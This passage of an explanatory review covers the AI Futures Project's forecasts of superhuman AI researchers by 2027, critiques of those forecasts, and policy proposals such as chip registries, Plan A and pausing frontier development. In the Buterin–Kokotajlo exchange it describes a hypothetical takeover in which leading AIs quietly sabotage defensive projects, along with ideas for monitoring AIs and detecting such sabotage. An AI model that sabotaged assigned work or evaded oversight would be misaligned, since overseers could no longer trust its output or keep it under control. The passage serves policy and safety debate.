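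By the same arithmetic, 1.7x requires nearly six times the labour, even before discoveries get harder. Kokotajlo's settings were the most aggressive of the three, yet they gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x in November. His assumption of a 2x coding uplift in August helps explain the low probability. The authors considered several changes to the model's inputs and structure but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. They estimated that AI's speed-up of research, one of the worst results in the February grading, was now five months ahead of the scenario.

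They then forecast when the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will arrive, using several methods. Most extend a recent trend, and one is Forethought researcher Tom Davidson's toy model of AI improving itself.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
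| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Toy model of AI improving itself | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The trends for research taste, reported uplift and task automation don't account for any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research, so they could be too slow. But staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them.

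The filtered model includes the further acceleration, but it is hard to know how far to trust it. The authors kept the old settings and discarded every run that did not match the 1.7x estimate. That result was very unlikely even under Kokotajlo's settings, so the remaining runs are extreme cases from a model that had just failed. In these runs, an AI typically has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The forecast moved later when the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, because this implied slower growth between the two dates.

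All the authors concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they used the forecast to argue for a pause. In August even Kokotajlo had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors' estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

### How well the evidence supports 2027

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. Cotra notes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI causes most of the current acceleration. The 80% behind the 1.7x figure is a guess that the public therefore has to take on trust. METR reports that its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret the redacted material.

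The public range is also wide. Applying the same 80% to METR's 1.3x and 3x gives AI-driven speed-ups of about 1.2x and 2.4x. The lower figure would not have been much of a surprise. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump in capability followed by the old rate of progress, and that only the scores of unreleased models make a lasting acceleration clear.

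Mowshowitz still thinks the move to earlier dates is correct, and that people should have made a large part of it months before, when the companies were already describing faster progress. The disagreement with the blog is fairly small. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

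Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. The findings count against the view that extra research labour is almost useless without faster growth in computing power, but they do not test the milder view that a shortage of computers would eventually limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. Davidson is less confident of an intelligence explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be, even though the project lists one of Davidson's models among its methods.

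Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not the computers Anthropic uses for experiments. A model by Greenblatt predicts that if the number of those computers grew at twice the usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even with no change in AI uplift. This is a plausible partial explanation, because a company whose researchers have become more productive would want to give them more computers.

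Tadepalli also doubts the large labour uplifts. Anthropic staff reported 12x in informal Slack polls, but even 7x would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep frontier models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. That implies an uplift of only about 1.3x, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Multiplying this by the 1.24x from experiments gives about 1.4x, the same as METR's estimate when it included all developers but well below 1.9x. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift was probably higher than the OpenAI survey suggests.

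The blog's 35–65% estimate for TED-AI depends on more than fast AI research. An AI that excels at AI research still has to become better than top experts in law, management and everything else, and Tadepalli points out that METR did not study this step. People who expect this step to be slow because useful data from those fields is hard to collect therefore have no reason to change their minds. This makes the case for SAR in 2027 stronger than the case for TED-AI by the end of that year, although the case for SAR still depends heavily on evidence from one company.

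Recent experience is still a reason to take the early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had underestimated it. But this does not show that forecasts made after a large upward revision are still too cautious.

### The forecasts from April 2025 to November 2026

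The milestone changes twice in this table, first to the easier automated coder and then to the harder SAR. The rows from August 2026 onward assume no deliberate slowdown.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
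| August 2026 (no slowdown) | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 (no slowdown) | SAR | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 (no slowdown) | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

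## What the blog says should be done, and whom it argues with

In April 2025 the blog's authors mainly asked AI companies to tell the public what they were building. By November 2026 they wanted the whole industry to stop improving its best AIs.

### The case against secrecy

Kokotajlo set out the earlier position in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that a company usually announces a new AI capability three to nine months after first having it. He expected the gap to widen around AGI, because the company's leaders would fear public anger, faster rivals and being shut down by the government. A few dozen employees would then have to judge whether the AI was aligned, meaning that it had the goals its makers intended. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Even if the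 AI was aligned, those few people could use it to seize power.

He had once opposed openness because he thought it would start a race. By 2025 he believed the race was happening anyway, and that China would learn about secret American projects even if the American public did not. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from Stalin.

His proposal starts with company heads promising not to build AGI in secret. Reporting rules, voluntary or legal, would take effect once an AI reached a set score on agreed tests. The company would then publish its internal models' best scores and give at least 10,000 outside researchers heavily monitored access to every model it was using itself. It would also publish a safety case, a written argument that it is not endangering the public, and let its employees criticize that argument openly. The weights, the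 numbers that make up a trained model, would stay secret.

The main drawback is that hostile governments and criminals would learn some things sooner. Kokotajlo thinks companies and officials exaggerate this, since China would know most of it from spying and a safety case does not help anyone build AI faster. In return, he expected 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to go into finding problems. His argument is stronger for documents than for access to the models. In its own policy post of August 2026, the group attributes much of China's progress to distillation, or training an AI on the output of a better one. A rival could attempt this through any of 10,000 accounts, and the monitoring would have to catch it.

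### A committee and a count of chips

In December 2025 the blog published *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Nick Marsh with two recommendations for the American government. Most of the group's staff tentatively agreed with them. The first was a joint select committee of Congress on AGI, in which a few well-informed members of both houses would spend about two years investigating what AI companies were doing and how the country should prepare. The committee could subpoena company leaders and hear classified evidence. Marsh thought the existing committees were too large and too busy for this.

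The other recommendation is a chip policy that would make a later deal with China possible. A registry would record the location and owner of every powerful AI chip. Intelligence agencies could find many of the chips abroad because large data centres are hard to hide and give off a lot of heat. Engineers would also develop equipment that makes a data centre "inference-only", able to run approved AIs but not to train new ones. Without such equipment, the only sure way to stop training is to unplug the chips, and AI companies would lobby hard against that because they would lose their main source of revenue.

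Marsh was unsure about export controls. They deny chips to China, but they also push China to build its own supply chain and encourage smuggling, which makes chips harder to count. Counting also gets harder every year as more chips come into use, so even someone who expects AGI in the 2040s has a reason to start counting early.

### Buterin's objection: defences improve too

AI 2027 ends badly because nobody can resist a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) disputes that people would be so helpless. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, points out that the scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029 but leaves people defenceless against a bioweapon in 2030. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by then, the second strongest can install air filters and sensors in buildings.

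He gives rough estimates for the biological defences. Better indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate notification of infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity, so even measles would not spread easily. Constant monitoring for unfamiliar viral sequences would also make it difficult to release a virus undetected.

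In computer security, an AI that finds bugs gives attackers an advantage only while developers lack one. Once developers have it too, they can remove the bugs before releasing the software. Buterin adds that if millions of superintelligent copies cannot write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence must be weaker than the scenario depicts. He wants people to have their own AIs to check what a stronger AI tells them, as a defense against persuasion. If time is short, it might be enough for politicians, officials and programmers to have them.

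These defences could deter an attack even if they could not win a war, because an AI that already holds a strong position might not risk an attack that could partly fail. But they work only if the leading AI does not control every police force and army, cannot hack everyone at once, and does not control what people read. Buterin therefore opposes helping one well-meaning company or country get far ahead, since this would leave everyone else unable to resist if its AI turned out badly. He still wants to delay superintelligence, and thinks a treaty on the most advanced hardware is probably the best way to do so.

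Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a real conflict would be messier than the one in the story, that longer timelines leave more room for defence, and that a single dominant AI is the wrong goal. But he doubts that trustworthy AIs would build the defences. By 2028 in his scenario, the leading AIs and their companies have absorbed or crushed most competitors, and the American government trusts them. The AIs able to design the filters and the secure code are then the ones planning the takeover, and they can quietly do the decisive parts badly. He thinks a trustworthy rival six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of each other, but he expects making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than that.

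Tom Davidson challenged both parts of this in the comments. He argued that takeovers and physical defences both take years to build up, so a six-month lag may not matter, and that sabotage could leave traces. For example, a company could ask its AI for the 50 best defensive projects, ask human experts separately, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what a missing idea meant, but accepted that a company whose whole staff distrusted its AI would be in a different situation.

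Buterin argues convincingly against the clean bioweapon attack, which Kokotajlo hardly defends. Kokotajlo's reply is strong within the scenario, where the AI has nearly won before it attacks, but it depends on one or two projects getting far ahead and on nobody else having a trustworthy AI. Buterin deliberately leaves aside whether superintelligence is dangerous by default, so he does not show where the trustworthy AI would come from. Kokotajlo challenged him to write his own branch of the scenario and predicted that he would get stuck at this point.

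### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will transform the world on anything like this schedule. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month as AI 2027, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. Someone has to turn a new AI method into a useful product, and people then have to reorganize their work around it. This is especially slow where mistakes can kill people. They also expect companies to keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means, such as audits and monitoring, and doubt that it will greatly outperform trained people at forecasting world events or persuasion.

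They favour resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, over keeping powerful AI in a few hands. An AI asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so the recipient's email filter is a better place to stop the fraud. They think restricting who may build AI would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

In July 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander's reply to *AI as Normal Technology*. Alexander argues that adoption is already faster than that paper suggests, because doctors, lawyers and programmers use chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. In any case, the AI 2027 scenario does not depend on hospitals or law firms adopting AI quickly, because its acceleration happens inside an AI company, which can put a new model to work on its own research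 immediately.

Slow adoption in hospitals is therefore weak evidence against AI 2027. A better test is whether AI research keeps accelerating as AIs do more of it, or stalls while they wait for experiments. So far, METR's findings at Anthropic support the blog's view. Another test is whether AIs that excel at research soon take over whole jobs in fields where data are scarce and errors have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor would also have to reconsider if an AI became far more persuasive than any person, or regularly got around ordinary controls.

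In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. They agree that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agree that alignment is unsolved, that transparency and auditing are useful, that governments need to be able to follow what the industry is doing, and that a secret intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI ever faster, would be bad. The blog's disclosure proposals therefore have some support from people who do not expect superintelligence soon. Its later proposals to limit AI development are much harder to justify on Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

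### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the group published its second large scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which it presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander's explanation of the scheme on Astral Codex Ten, starts with chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and a few factories make them, so inspectors from both countries could track each new chip from the factory. Customer records and the size of data centres would help them find about 98.5% of existing chips. All of these would go into licensed data centres that the other country may inspect, with equipment that shows what the chips are doing. The authors think China would agree because it shares some of the same fears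 and is losing the race.

A reader's outline, hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, adds that all new training stops while the countries negotiate, and that companies must publish their algorithms afterwards. The two countries then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the most brilliant humans and set huge numbers of such AIs to work on alignment. Nobody has to trust these AIs completely, because they stay in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Superintelligence comes only after the researchers are very sure they have solved alignment.

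The authors do not want to wait much longer than this, because treaties tend to collapse and better algorithms make cheating easier. They also calculate that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need somewhat more than a decade to become a decisive threat. Meanwhile, the economy in the story roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

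A serious objection comes from Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Plan A holds back software while the stock of computing power keeps growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the explosion would otherwise have taken a year, the collapse of the deal would shorten it to:

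- 365 days / 5² ≈ 15 days in 2033
- 365 days / 5⁴ ≈ 14 hours in 2040

The authors knew of this problem, and their answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would put its data centres within the other's reach, America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. Its chips would stop working unless the other country kept sending coded permission, so a country that cheated would lose its chips.

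Forethought doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. In a nuclear standoff, fear of retaliation discourages the first attack, but here it would discourage the punishment, because if China destroyed a cheating America's data centres, America would destroy China's in return. China would also end up relatively weaker. In 2040 under the plan, China has 20% of the world's computing power and America has 35%, but China has only 8% of the protected reserves that would survive, while America has 80%. To stop America from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy.

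Forethought leans towards freezing the number of chips first and letting software improve slowly, because a government can add chips later but will be very reluctant to destroy them. The drawback is that software progress may favour AIs whose reasoning nobody can read, whereas plentiful computing power allows large AIs that reason in readable text. How much the objection matters also depends on what would happen without the plan. If an unregulated intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, speeding it up does little extra harm. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented the explosion altogether, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to prevent.

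It is also unclear whether Washington would ever do this. Alexander acknowledges that the story assumes America has foresight and good judgement, and that only other countries have to behave believably.

### Slowing American companies first

Plan A starts with a treaty, but the American government could act sooner on its own. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in about a week and published in August, offers four options for domestic regulation.

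| Option | What the government limits | Who checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers | Auditors inside the companies | Companies can stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | Auditors, and anyone who reads the published work | Slows progress most at lower capability levels, where it matters less |
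| Older AIs only | Companies do AI research only with AIs that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors who review what the AIs are doing | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Each company stays below a set chance of catastrophe per month | Several outside assessors, whose estimates the government averages | Estimates are subjective and open to pressure |

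The proposal would begin with the pause, move to either the minimum shares or the older-AIs rule, and add the risk limit once competent assessors exist. Companies would have to publish their safety research because regulators cannot easily tell it from research that makes AI more capable. A company that used its safety share to improve its AI would pay for all the work and hand the results to its competitors. But publication may make the safety research less useful, since companies will not want to reveal their best code.

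The nine-month rule slows companies a great deal if AI is improving explosively, but they lose little if it is improving slowly, because a nine-month-old model is then nearly as good as a new one. People who doubt that explosive progress is coming therefore have less reason to oppose the rule.

For the risk limit, the authors suggest an average of roughly 1% per company per month. Their example has three companies and 18 months between the automated coder and TED-AI at full speed, with a 75% chance of an AI takeover that regulation reduces to about 40%. The 1% fits if the period stays at 18 months:

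1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

But the regulation is supposed to lengthen that period. If it adds a year, the same limit allows

1 − 0.99^(3 × 30) ≈ 60%,

and keeping the total to 40% would take a limit of about 0.6%. Even 1% in total would be extraordinary by the standards of other industries, as the authors acknowledge. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

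One objection is that China would win if American companies slowed down. The authors put the American lead at four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it would have fewer American models and algorithms to copy. The government could let companies speed up again if China got close. American companies are also so poorly protected against spies that racing ahead might just give China better AI. This is a reasonable defence of a short slowdown, but by the authors' estimate, American action alone would gain at most a year or so.

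### When to start

In August the whole team favoured aggressive limits starting roughly at the automated coder milestone. They disagreed about whether to impose them immediately, partly because they expected the milestone at very different times. Slowing down early mainly delays the automated coder and does less to lengthen the takeoff that follows, where much of the danger may lie. But a government that waits for the milestone may recognize it too late.

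Everyone on the team supported starting with arrangements for auditors and with trials, such as reserving 5–20% of computing power for safety research. Some sceptics also favour this kind of preparation. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues see evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but are less sure how much it will speed up AI or how dangerous it will be. Their organization, the Institute for Progress, still recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

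AI Futures Project says Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026. Six weeks later, Lifland and colleagues, who now forecast that superhuman AI researchers were likely in 2027, called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow development. Ideally, they want every company to pause first and governments to reach an international agreement afterwards. They argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous, and that China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the weights.

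Of the blog's proposals, the call for an immediate pause depends most on short timelines. If automated researchers were ten years away, a pause in 2026 would use up much of the American lead long before the dangerous period, but disclosure rules and a chip registry would still be useful when that period came.

Even if the forecast is right, there is little time. The August estimate is that a pause could last about a year before China catches up, and Alexander estimates that the equipment for verifying a deal is one to two years away. The August post's fallback for countries that have not prepared is to shut down most of their AI chips temporarily, the expensive outcome that Marsh's inference-only equipment was meant to avoid.
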